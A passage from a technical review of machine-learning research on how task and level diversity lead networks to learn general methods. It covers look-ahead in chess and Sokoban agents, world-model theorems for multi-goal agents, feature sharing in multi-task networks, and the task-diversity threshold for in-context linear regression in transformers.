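This is good evidence that the network takes a future move into account, but weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compared it with others. They also selected puzzles likely to require look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers alternative lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though both depended heavily on the position. Even so, a network with 15 layers can't keep calculating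 until it finds an answer, whereas a general search procedure can go deeper when a problem requires it. The Sokoban network does this to some extent when it has more time.

Even when a general mechanism such as look-ahead works correctly, a heuristic that is right most of the time can override it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the same network had the right answer at an intermediate layer and then gave a wrong one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers overrode it in favour of safer moves, even in some positions with a forced checkmate. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

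The chess network is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent on whether variety alone produces look-ahead, because it saw a great variety of positions but was also trained to imitate the output of a search. Its training data came from games that an earlier network played with the help of tree search, and its task was to predict which moves that search had preferred.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

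In Sokoban the levels vary and the goal stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered the opposite case, where one agent has to achieve many goals in one environment. They proved that any agent that does this well enough must have learned how the environment works, whatever its design or training.

The world model in this theorem is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the state in full, that the probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far.

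A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the optimum. Then, for n greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

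|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Sub-goals in sequence (n) | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. For an event with probability P = 0.01, when n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's model may not represent whether the event can happen.

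The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices in a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent's goal is to pull the lever 100 times and achieve whichever of two results it chose with its first action: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching when k is about 70. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of the probability. A less capable agent may switch in the wrong place, so the error in the estimate grows with δ.

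The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent must reach every goal with its next action, even perfect choices place no useful limits on the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it prefers one lever to another, the chances of success could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. A longer goal can set a threshold, such as 70 successes in 100 pulls, and the choice then depends on the size of the probability. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that see only part of their environment. Two agents can make the same choices on even bets while predicting different futures, and telling them apart requires bets with varying thresholds.

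Real agents seldom do reasonably well on every goal, as the theorem requires, so Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as one would expect from the theorem.

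### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on what an agent can do, not on how it was trained, so variety in training matters only if it produces the required ability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training tasks, and the proof needs only n suitably chosen goals. An agent that generalises well must have a world model even if it trained on only a few goals, and training on a million goals doesn't guarantee one if the agent handles long sequences badly.

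The theorem also leaves open how the network stores or uses the information. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because anyone could work out the probabilities from its entries. A network with a separate circuit for each goal would satisfy it too. The break-even calculation gives a reason to expect a single shared model, since many goals can reuse the same probabilities, but this calculation is a separate argument with its own assumptions.

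*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes the internal representations of transformers trained on geometric tasks about the positions of cities. Training on a single task produced maps that varied from case to case, while training on several tasks made the maps more alike. This suggests that varied tasks push networks towards a common representation of the world, although a network can still have separate circuits for using the same map in different tasks.

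Two other papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't see their whole environment and that act with some randomness. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task it faces. The agent must then rely on its own experience, so any information about the world has to be in its memory. This brings the theory closer to experiments that decode a network's memory, as in Sokoban.

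Such information doesn't always develop from reward alone. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent agents to find food and avoid predators in a new 96 × 96 arena every episode, with a view of only 9 × 11 squares. The agents explored first and later returned directly to food patches they had found. But in some experiments, the agents were also trained to predict their own position. Without this training, agents in large arenas did worse and could not keep track of where they were.

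### How much of this is due to variety?

The Sokoban agent confirms part of the 2019 prediction, namely that ordinary training on varied situations can produce an internal search nobody designed. It is much less clear that the variety was responsible. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but measured only behaviour. The studies that examined the agents' internals used agents trained on the full set of 900,000 levels, so they offer no comparison with agents trained on fewer.

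Newer behavioural evidence is mixed. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained on one set of tasks and then moved to another. When the first set contained more layouts, object assignments or room connections, the agents' initial performance on the second set was closer to the level they had reached on the first, and their initial predictions of future reward were more accurate.

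*Witness* (2026), on the other hand, describes training a model on puzzle games with fixed levels. The gains carried over to unseen levels with the same rules, and the paper concludes that variety in the rules matters more than variety in the levels. The model could already complete some levels before this training, whereas the Sokoban agents learned everything from the game. A network that starts with general methods may need less variety to apply them to new levels.

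The task also matters. In Sokoban, a careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent fails, so heuristics alone may not be enough. Training on a game with just as many levels but no irreversible mistakes might produce good heuristics and no planning.

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents on different numbers of levels and measure how much each one depends on its path channels. The agents would have to be equally good on their own training levels, but reward-based training with 1,000 levels did not achieve this. When Guez and colleagues instead trained networks to imitate an expert player, networks of both sizes reached similarly low errors on small training sets. Imitation would remove the exploration problem, but if the expert planned its moves, the networks might learn to plan from its example, as the chess network may have done.

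## Simple multi-task networks: the cost and speed of sharing

The Sokoban agents are too complicated for anyone to calculate how extra levels should change their circuits. Such calculations are possible for small networks with one or two hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). A feature is a quantity computed from the input, such as the position of a road's edge in a picture. When several tasks need the same feature in these small networks, one shared copy needs smaller weights than separate copies and takes less time to learn.

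### Early work on related tasks

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to predict a steering direction from a simulated image of a road. Some networks had only this task. Others also predicted eight properties of the image, such as the positions of the road's edges and the number of lanes, using the same hidden layer for all nine outputs. Both kinds saw the same images, but the extra tasks reduced the steering error by about 16% compared with the best single-task network. The advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled the answers to the extra tasks among the images, so the extra outputs helped only if they carried information related to steering.

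In another experiment, Caruana trained one network on 120 functions such as "if A is above one half, output B, otherwise output C". Each function used three of six variables. Functions with more variables in common depended on more of the same hidden units, while functions with none in common tended to use different ones. The training data did not label which functions were related, so ordinary training had produced both sharing and specialisation, depending on how much the tasks overlapped.

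Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, calculated how many training examples related tasks need. Suppose that k tasks can all use the same d features, and that W weights compute these features from the input. Leaving out constants and the terms for accuracy, the number of examples that is enough for each task grows like

d + W/k.

The tasks share the features the network learns, but the network must still learn how to combine them for each task. With d = 10 and W = 10,000, the formula gives 10,010 for one task, 110 per task for 100 tasks and 11 per task for 10,000 tasks. The total over all tasks, W + d·k, has the same form as the length of the general method in the break-even calculation.

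Baxter also showed that features learned on enough tasks will probably work on new tasks from the same source. The proof requires a number of tasks proportional to W, which is probably far more than necessary. In an experiment that Baxter cites, features with several hundred thousand weights were trained on only 400 Japanese characters, yet they were good enough to classify some 2,600 others. But the theory assumes a learner that looks for features common to all the tasks, so it doesn't explain why gradient descent would find them.

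### The saving under weight decay

Weight decay is one reason. A ReLU, the standard hidden unit, outputs its weighted input if this is positive and zero otherwise. Let u be the size of its incoming weights and v the weight from the unit to an output. Doubling u and halving v leaves the network's output unchanged, so only the product c = uv matters. This product is how strongly the task uses the feature.

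The weight-decay penalty is then ½(u² + v²). (The half only keeps the results tidy.) Since v = c/u, the penalty for one task is

½(u² + c²/u²),

which is smallest when u² = c. The penalty is then c, so k tasks with separate copies of the feature cost k·c.

If the k tasks share one unit, it has one set of incoming weights and k outgoing weights, each equal to c/u. The penalty is

½(u² + k·c²/u²).

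This is smallest when u² = √k·c. Both terms in the bracket then equal √k·c, so the shared copy costs √k·c in total.

With 16 tasks and c = 1, separate copies need 16 units, each with incoming and outgoing weights of size 1. The squares add up to 32, so the penalty is 16. A single shared unit has incoming weights of size 2 and sixteen outgoing weights of ½. The squares add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the penalty is 4. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* proves more generally that weight decay favours networks whose outputs all depend on the same few units.

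Sharing has no fixed overhead in this calculation, so it saves weight from the second task onwards. A threshold appears only if the general feature needs more weight than the alternatives. Suppose each task has its own shortcut with strength 1, while the general feature needs strength 10 to do the same job. Then the weight penalty is k for k shortcuts and 10√k for the shared feature, so the shared feature has the smaller penalty only when there are more than 100 tasks. These values are illustrative, but they show how weight decay could create a diversity threshold.

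However, sharing a unit doesn't prove that two tasks have much in common. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) shows that, under weight decay, a network trained on several tasks can learn very different functions from networks trained on each task separately. This result does not require the tasks to be similar.

### Which features networks reuse

The calculation extends to tasks that use a feature at different strengths. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) shows that for two tasks with strengths c₁ and c₂, the cost of sharing is proportional to √(c₁² + c₂²). Reusing a feature that is already important for one task therefore adds little to the cost. If one task uses a feature at strength 10, a second task can use it at strength 1 for an extra cost of 0.05, compared with 1 for a new unit.

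To test this, Lippl and Lindsey generated training data from small networks whose features they knew. The auxiliary task had 1,024 examples, and they varied the number for the main task. When both tasks depended on the same six features, networks trained on both did better on the main task than networks trained on it alone. The benefit remained when the tasks shared only some features. There, jointly trained networks also did better than networks that could only recombine the auxiliary task's features, so they must have learned new features as well as reusing old ones.

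When the main task's features were similar but not identical to the auxiliary task's (a cosine similarity of 0.9), joint training helped only if main-task examples were scarce. The bias towards sharing applies only to tasks that use exactly the same unit, so a jointly trained network puts similar features in separate units. Training on the auxiliary task first and then the main task worked better, because the network could start from an existing feature and adjust it.

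Joint training also helped little when the main task needed only a few of the auxiliary task's features. Lippl and Lindsey proved an exact trade-off in which the more strongly the penalty favours reusing existing features, the less it favours using only a few of them.

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest weights, which approximates what gradient descent does. The researchers also tried deeper networks on photographs, with two categories as the main task and 98 others as the auxiliary task. Joint training improved accuracy in a convolutional network, a common design for images, but not in a transformer.

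### Why shared features learn faster

Sharing can also win without any penalty on the weights, because shared features learn faster. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how long a two-layer linear network takes to learn a pattern. Such a network only multiplies and adds. Let s be the strength of the pattern, meaning how strongly it links inputs to outputs in the training data, and let a and b be the weights that carry it through the first and second layers. Under gradient descent these change according to

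τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the speed of training and s − ab is the remaining error. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning starts very slowly when both are small. If a = b, the time for the product ab to grow from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

Learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s. If τ = 1 and the product starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after 1.0 units of time, when a pattern of strength 1 is still less than 1% learned. The weaker pattern takes 3.5 units to be half learned.

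Now suppose that k outputs need the same pattern, each at strength s, and that one hidden unit serves them all. The errors of all k outputs contribute to the change in its incoming weight a. If b is the weight to each output and B = √k·b, the equations become

τ da/dt = B(√k·s − aB), τ dB/dt = a(√k·s − aB).

These are the original equations with √k·s in place of s. A unit that serves 16 outputs therefore learns as if its pattern were four times as strong. Units that serve only one output learn more slowly, and once the shared unit has removed most of the error, they have little left to learn from and almost stop growing.

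### The race between pathways

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended this analysis to networks with gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each input. Their network takes M kinds of input and produces M kinds of output, which makes M² possible routes, each of them a task. Every kind of input has its own first-layer weights and every kind of output its own last-layer weights. The middle layer could have a separate pathway for each route, or several routes could share one. If P routes share each pathway and the network trains on all M² routes, then

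τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) · B₂B₁(S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) · B₁²(S − B₂B₁²D).

B₁ is the strength of a pattern in the first and last layers, and B₂ is its strength in the middle layer. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs, and D measures how much the inputs vary along it. The bracket is the remaining error, as before.

With ten kinds of input and ten of output, there are 100 routes. If each has its own pathway (P = 1), the factors at the front of the two equations are both 0.01. If all the routes share one pathway (P = 100), the factor is 0.1 for the outer layers and 1 for the middle layer. At the same weights, the outer layers therefore learn ten times as fast as they would with separate pathways, and the middle layer a hundred times as fast. In a network that contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one learns first.

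A shared pathway can also handle routes that were absent from training. It represents an item the same way for every kind of input, so an output layer that has learned to use this representation can use it for all of them. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training each kind of input with only some of the outputs. With few outputs per input, the network did well on the trained routes and badly on the others. Once each input had trained with about 40% of the outputs, the network also did well on the untrained routes. This is a diversity threshold, measured as the fraction of possible routes included in training. They found a similar threshold with handwritten digits and small photographs, using transformations such as rotated images and reordered labels to create up to 10,000 routes.

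The result depends on starting with small weights. Networks that started with large weights learned the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones. Large random weights provide enough features to fit the training data, so the internal representations hardly change and never become shared. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) likewise finds that the initial weights influence whether units specialise, which affects how much a network forgets when it learns a second task.

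The researchers also set the gates by hand, so the network did not have to learn which kind of input and output was relevant. The experiment therefore shows that sharing prevails when the routing is provided, but an ordinary network has to learn the routing itself.

### Mixed solutions in ReLU networks

A ReLU network creates its own gates, because each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied which gates such a network learns. The network received an object and a context, and had to list the object's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one.

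With three contexts, the network developed one group of units that was always active and three groups that were each active in two contexts. No unit was specific to a single context, although one might expect a specialised group for each context alongside a shared group for the common properties. Jarvis and colleagues showed that the arrangement the network developed learns faster than any other that such a network could implement on this task.

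Suppose that a property should have the value 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two. The always-active group learns the average, ⅓, and the other groups correct it. One set of values that works is:

| Context | Always active | Off in context 1 | Off in context 2 | Off in context 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| 2 | ⅓ | −⅔ | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| 3 | ⅓ | −⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

No group computes the property alone, and each produces errors that the others cancel. Removing the group that is off in context 1 would leave the answer unchanged in that context but raise it from 0 to ⅔ in contexts 2 and 3. An ablation test would correctly show that contexts 2 and 3 share this group, but the group can't compute the property by itself in either context.

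In tests with up to five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all contexts but one, so sharing increased with the number of contexts. This is probably because a group learns faster when it is active on more of the data, but has to be inactive in at least one context to distinguish between them. Adding a second hidden layer made the first layer completely shared and moved the gating to the second. However, every object appeared in every context during training, so these experiments don't show whether sharing helps with new combinations of object and context.

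*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes a similar difference between layers in a network with three hidden layers, trained to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Weights in the earlier layers tended to support several of these calculations, while those in the deeper layers tended to support fewer.

The inputs also influence what a network shares, and in ReLU networks they may matter more than the tasks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, considered objects that vary in shape and colour, and asked whether a network represents the difference between a square and a circle in the same way for red and blue objects. They measured this by the cosine similarity α of the two directions in the network's activations. In a two-layer linear network, training ends with

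α = (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r = √(ν_x·ν_y).

Here ν_x measures how much the effect of shape on the inputs depends on colour, relative to its overall effect, and ν_y measures the same for the correct outputs. If ν_x = 0.64 and ν_y = 0.25, then α = 0.43. If the tasks ask about shape and colour separately, ν_y = 0 and the directions align perfectly, whatever the inputs are. In ReLU networks, α depends less on the outputs and more on the inputs, so changing the tasks may do less to produce a shared representation than the linear theory suggests.

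### Tasks that interfere

Sharing is harmful when two tasks require different values of the same weights. Suppose a single weight w determines the answers to two tasks, and one requires w = 1 and the other w = −1. Training on both with squared error ends at w = 0, which is wrong for both. *CRLoMTL* (2026) gives the usual test for such a conflict. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the shared weights. If g₁ · g₂ < 0, a small gradient descent step on one task increases the other task's loss. In the example, giving each task its own output weight would remove the conflict, because one could be positive and the other negative. Whether tasks interfere therefore depends on where in the network they stop sharing weights.

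Tasks can also interfere when their gradients don't conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports that training one network to predict both electrical resistivity and hardness made its predictions worse. The paper attributes this partly to a negative cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients, but the value was −0.0002, which is effectively zero. Its more convincing explanation is that the two tasks need different features, and the shared layers learn a compromise that suits neither.

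Gradients are an imperfect guide to shared mechanisms. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) finds that comparing them works well when both tasks use the same molecules as training examples, but becomes less reliable as the overlap shrinks, because the comparison then partly measures differences between the molecules instead of the tasks. *CORE-MTL* (2026) argues that conflicting gradients are often only a symptom of shared shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answers in training but not elsewhere. Weight decay and the race between pathways could both encourage such shortcuts, since a shortcut that serves many tasks gets the same smaller weight penalty and faster learning as a genuinely general feature.

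One task can also drive another away from a shared solution. Caruana constructed two tasks that had one good solution in common and one each of their own. When training on neither task favoured that task's own solution, joint training usually led both to the common one. When training on the first task strongly favoured its own solution, the second task usually ended up with its own too, although training on it alone favoured neither.

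Separate modules are sometimes better. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained on problems made up of independent parts. Adding noise that depended on the units' activity led the networks to develop separate modules, and modular structure helped them handle new combinations of the parts. But separating weights by task also has risks. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) cites earlier work in which making shared weights task-specific removed conflicts between tasks but caused transformers to overfit, meaning they fitted their training data at the expense of new examples.

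## Linear regression from examples: how many training tasks a general method needs

A transformer that learns in context has to infer its task from the examples in its input, whereas simple multi-task networks usually have a separate output for each task. The transformer could pick whichever training task fits the examples best, or fit a new task from scratch. In linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, researchers can calculate exactly what each method would predict and compare a trained network's predictions with both.

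*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that transformers can learn the second method. Each training sequence used a new function with 20 coefficients, and the trained network predicted unseen functions about as well as least squares, the standard way of fitting a line or plane to data. But the supply of training tasks was unlimited, so the network could not have memorised them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the supply and measured how many tasks a network needs before it can fit new ones.

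### The experiment and its two ideal predictors

A task in this experiment is a list w of eight coefficients. Each input x is a list of eight random numbers, and the output is

y = w·x + noise,

where w·x is the sum of each coefficient times the matching input, and the noise has a variance of σ² = 0.25. The researchers drew M tasks at random before training began. For every training sequence they picked one of these tasks and generated 16 new pairs of x and y, and the network had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Because the inputs and the noise were always new, the network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences.

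The main network had eight layers and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. It trained on 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 per task when M = 2^14 (16,384).

The best possible predictor for the training tasks is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It has a list of the M tasks and takes a weighted average of them:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M·w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

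The sum runs over the examples seen so far. A task that fits them badly gets a weight close to zero, and the weights add up to one.

The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which has no list. It chooses the w that minimises Σⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|², a compromise between fitting the examples and keeping the coefficients small. The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. In Bayesian terms, dMMSE assumes that only the M training tasks exist, while ridge assumes that tasks come from the normal distribution that the researchers used to generate them.

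A one-dimensional example shows how much the dMMSE and ridge estimates can differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.5. For w = +1 the squared error is 0.25, which gives a weight proportional to exp(−0.5) = 0.607. For w = −1 the squared error is 2.25, which gives exp(−4.5) = 0.011. dMMSE therefore estimates w as (0.607 − 0.011)/(0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96, while ridge estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

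If the true task is w = +1 and noise lowered the output, dMMSE is almost exactly right and ridge is off by 0.6. If the true task is a new one with w = 0.5, ridge is off by 0.1 and dMMSE by 0.46. More examples would not help dMMSE here: after four identical ones, ridge estimates 0.47, while dMMSE puts almost all its probability on w = 1.

### The diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's errors closely matched dMMSE's. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew further, its errors moved from dMMSE's towards ridge's, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

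This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by another method. They kept the M tasks fixed and trained on more sequences, using either larger batches or longer training. With M up to 2^14, the extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge. With 2^15 tasks (32,768) or more, it moved them closer to ridge. The diversity threshold therefore lies between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and the researchers expect the change to become abrupt as training per task grows without limit.

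They also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 2^5 training tasks, it did no better than dMMSE on these. With 2^10 it beat dMMSE but not ridge, and with 2^15 it did as well as ridge.

A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold of about 2^11.5, or roughly 2,900 tasks. When it trained on 2^10 tasks or fewer, its predictions approached ridge for a while and then turned towards dMMSE. The time of closest approach grew in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. With more than 2^10 tasks this rule broke down, and the network was still getting closer to ridge when training ended, even after two million steps. It might still turn towards dMMSE with more training, particularly since the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of each run. But the sudden break suggests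 that something other than too little training keeps the network general.

### Why the network does not minimise its own training loss

Above the threshold, the network does not learn the solution with the lowest training loss. That solution is dMMSE, because the training sequences come only from the M tasks. Further training instead moves the network towards ridge, which has a higher training loss.

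One possible explanation is that the network stores the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring dMMSE, replacing each training task with a cloud of similar ones. They chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. With 2^13 or more training tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred version.

Another is that the training tasks are so numerous that every new task lies close to one of them. If so, the threshold should grow exponentially with the number of coefficients, because the space of possible tasks does. For networks large enough to handle all three problem sizes, the threshold was roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 coefficients, 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32, so it only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled. With 2^20 tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge at every size, while dMMSE fell further behind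 as the number of coefficients grew.

The researchers also found a sign that networks trained on more tasks than the threshold are alike internally. They averaged the weights of a small network trained on M tasks with those of one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. The averaged network had almost the same training loss as the two originals when M was at least about 2^13, but a much higher loss when M was smaller. Averaging usually fails when two networks solve a problem in different ways, so this suggests that the two networks share a solution. However, they started from the same initial weights, which makes a match more likely, and the test does not identify any circuits.

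### Compression pressure

Raventós and colleagues changed several features of the experiment to see which ones moved the threshold:

| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| More training sequences per task | None |
| More coefficients per task | Rises roughly in proportion |
| Stronger weight decay | Falls |
| Wider residual stream, small network | Rises |
| More layers, small network | Rises |
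| Wider residual stream, main network | None |

The effect of weight decay fits the idea that compression pressure favours general methods. Suppose, for illustration, that memorising M tasks lowers the training loss by 100/M, since dMMSE's advantage over ridge shrinks as the tasks become denser, but needs larger weights that add λM to the penalty, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Memorising then reduces the total of loss and penalty only while 100/M is greater than λM, or M is below 10/√λ. This threshold is 1,000 tasks with λ = 0.0001 and 100 with λ = 0.01.

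However, with stronger weight decay, networks trained on more tasks than the threshold were also further from ridge regression, so they generalised from fewer tasks but less accurately. And if λ is zero, memorising is always the better option in this model, yet the real networks had a threshold even without weight decay. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the cause is some form of implicit regularisation, meaning a simplicity bias in the training process itself.

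The finding that more training data had no effect is harder to reconcile with compression. The total description length also counts the bits that encode the data. If storing the tasks takes an extra million bits but saves 0.01 bits on each training sequence, the saving equals the extra storage after 100 million sequences. More data should therefore raise the threshold. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a Bayesian theory of training that also implies that enough data will always favour the more complex solution with the lower loss. In the small network, however, eight times as much data did not move the threshold. Either the networks need far more data than anyone has tried, or training dynamics keep them from reaching the memorising solution.

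### Capacity

Limited capacity could explain why a network stays general even though memorising would lower its loss. Raventós and colleagues infer that capacity limits their small network but not their main one. By the usual formula for this design, the main network has about 1.6 million weights and the small one about 200,000. The main network's threshold is also about eight times as high, as expected if a network generalises once it runs out of room for tasks. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold any further.

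A rough estimate also suggests that the main network has enough storage for the full list of tasks. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold about 5.7 million bits. Divided among 2^15 tasks with eight coefficients each, that is more than 20 bits per coefficient, far more precision than the noisy examples require. But to behave like dMMSE, the network must also compare the examples with every task on the list in a single pass, and it may run out of computation before it runs out of storage.

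*Dynamics of Transient Structure* reports a similar difficulty. Capacity could explain its threshold only if its main network, with about 2.65 million weights, couldn't implement dMMSE for even about 256 tasks. The paper doesn't rule this out, and its smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds.

Networks can also memorise only some of their training tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next one. When trained on more than about 2^8 chains, the network memorised only a fraction of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests that it would memorise none if trained on more than about 5,000.

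A model with more weights does not always generalise better. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simple attention models on tasks in which the output is a curved function of a weighted sum. One model had about 1,000 trainable attention weights and the other about 312,000. After training on 1.2 million sequences from only 24 tasks, the larger model had a lower error on those tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new ones (0.657 against 0.354). Training on more tasks removed the larger model's advantage on the training tasks. The two models also apply their nonlinear step at different points, so size may not be the only cause of these differences.

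### How widely the tasks spread

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from every direction in the space of coefficients, so their M measures only the number of tasks. Goddard and colleagues drew theirs from a cap on a sphere, and show that having many tasks is not enough. Their networks did well across the whole sphere only when the half-angle of the cap was at least about 120°, or 135° when the outputs were noisy.

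Unlike the first threshold, this second one stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of coefficients, and it was the same in networks with two, three and ten layers. A cap of 120° covers 75% of the sphere when tasks have three coefficients and about 94% when they have ten, so the share of tasks covered can't determine the threshold. Nobody has yet derived the angle from theory.

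As in the experiment with M tasks, the network generalises by departing from the ideal predictor for its training data. That predictor's estimates always lie within the cap, so its best possible estimate for a new task on the far side of the sphere is the nearest point in the cap. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more already did better than this on the most distant tasks, though not yet well.

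Specialisation also helped when the input contained only a few examples. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° then predicted tasks from their own cap better than least squares did. A few examples give little evidence about the task, so it helps to know where tasks usually lie.

When the researchers varied both the number of training tasks and their spread, networks trained on too few tasks did badly on all new tasks, even those inside the cap. The number of tasks needed depended on the spread, because a few tasks spread over a wide cap leave large gaps between them.

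Goddard and colleagues tried at most 2,048 training tasks, well below the threshold for Raventós and colleagues' main network, but the two numbers are not comparable. Goddard and colleagues gave the network 50 examples instead of 16, usually without noise, and counted it as general once its error was low enough. They did not test whether further training would move it towards memorising.

### Directions in the space of tasks

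A simpler model shows why the number of tasks and their directions are related. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a single attention layer without the usual softmax step, which turns attention scores into proportions. The main part of its prediction is

ŷ = x·Γm, where m = (1/ℓ)·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The layer multiplies each of the ℓ example inputs by the corresponding output and averages the results. For suitably scaled random inputs, this average m is a noisy estimate of the task w. The matrix Γ, which the layer learns in training, corrects the estimate.

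If tasks have d coefficients, Γ has about d² entries, too few to store a long list of tasks. It can only learn which directions the tasks lie in. When the number of training tasks, k, is smaller than d, the tasks have no component in some directions, and Γ can treat anything in those directions as noise. This improves predictions on the training tasks but makes them much worse on new ones. Once k exceeds d, random tasks span every direction, so Γ can no longer do this.

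Lu and colleagues calculated the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. With very long inputs and plenty of training data, it is

gap = C·(1 − k/d) if k < d, and 0 if k > d,

where C depends on the noise and on the ratio of training data to input length. With 100 coefficients, 50 tasks leave half of the maximum gap and 100 tasks remove it. Under less ideal conditions the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to d/k. For dMMSE to close the gap, the number of tasks would have to grow exponentially with d.

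Small transformers with softmax attention and MLP blocks made the same transition at slightly fewer than d tasks. If that held generally, eight coefficients should need only about eight tasks, yet the network of Raventós and colleagues still behaved like dMMSE with 64 tasks and reached its threshold only above 16,000. Part of the difference is that the two groups measured different things. The performance gap between seen and unseen tasks can be small at far fewer tasks than it takes for extra training to stop favouring memorisation. The amount of data also differed. Lu and colleagues trained their transformers repeatedly on a fixed set of 4,000 to 64,000 sequences, which gave them much less opportunity to learn each task precisely than 128 million new sequences would. Finally, a single linear layer is poor at memorising individual tasks, so it loses less by generalising.

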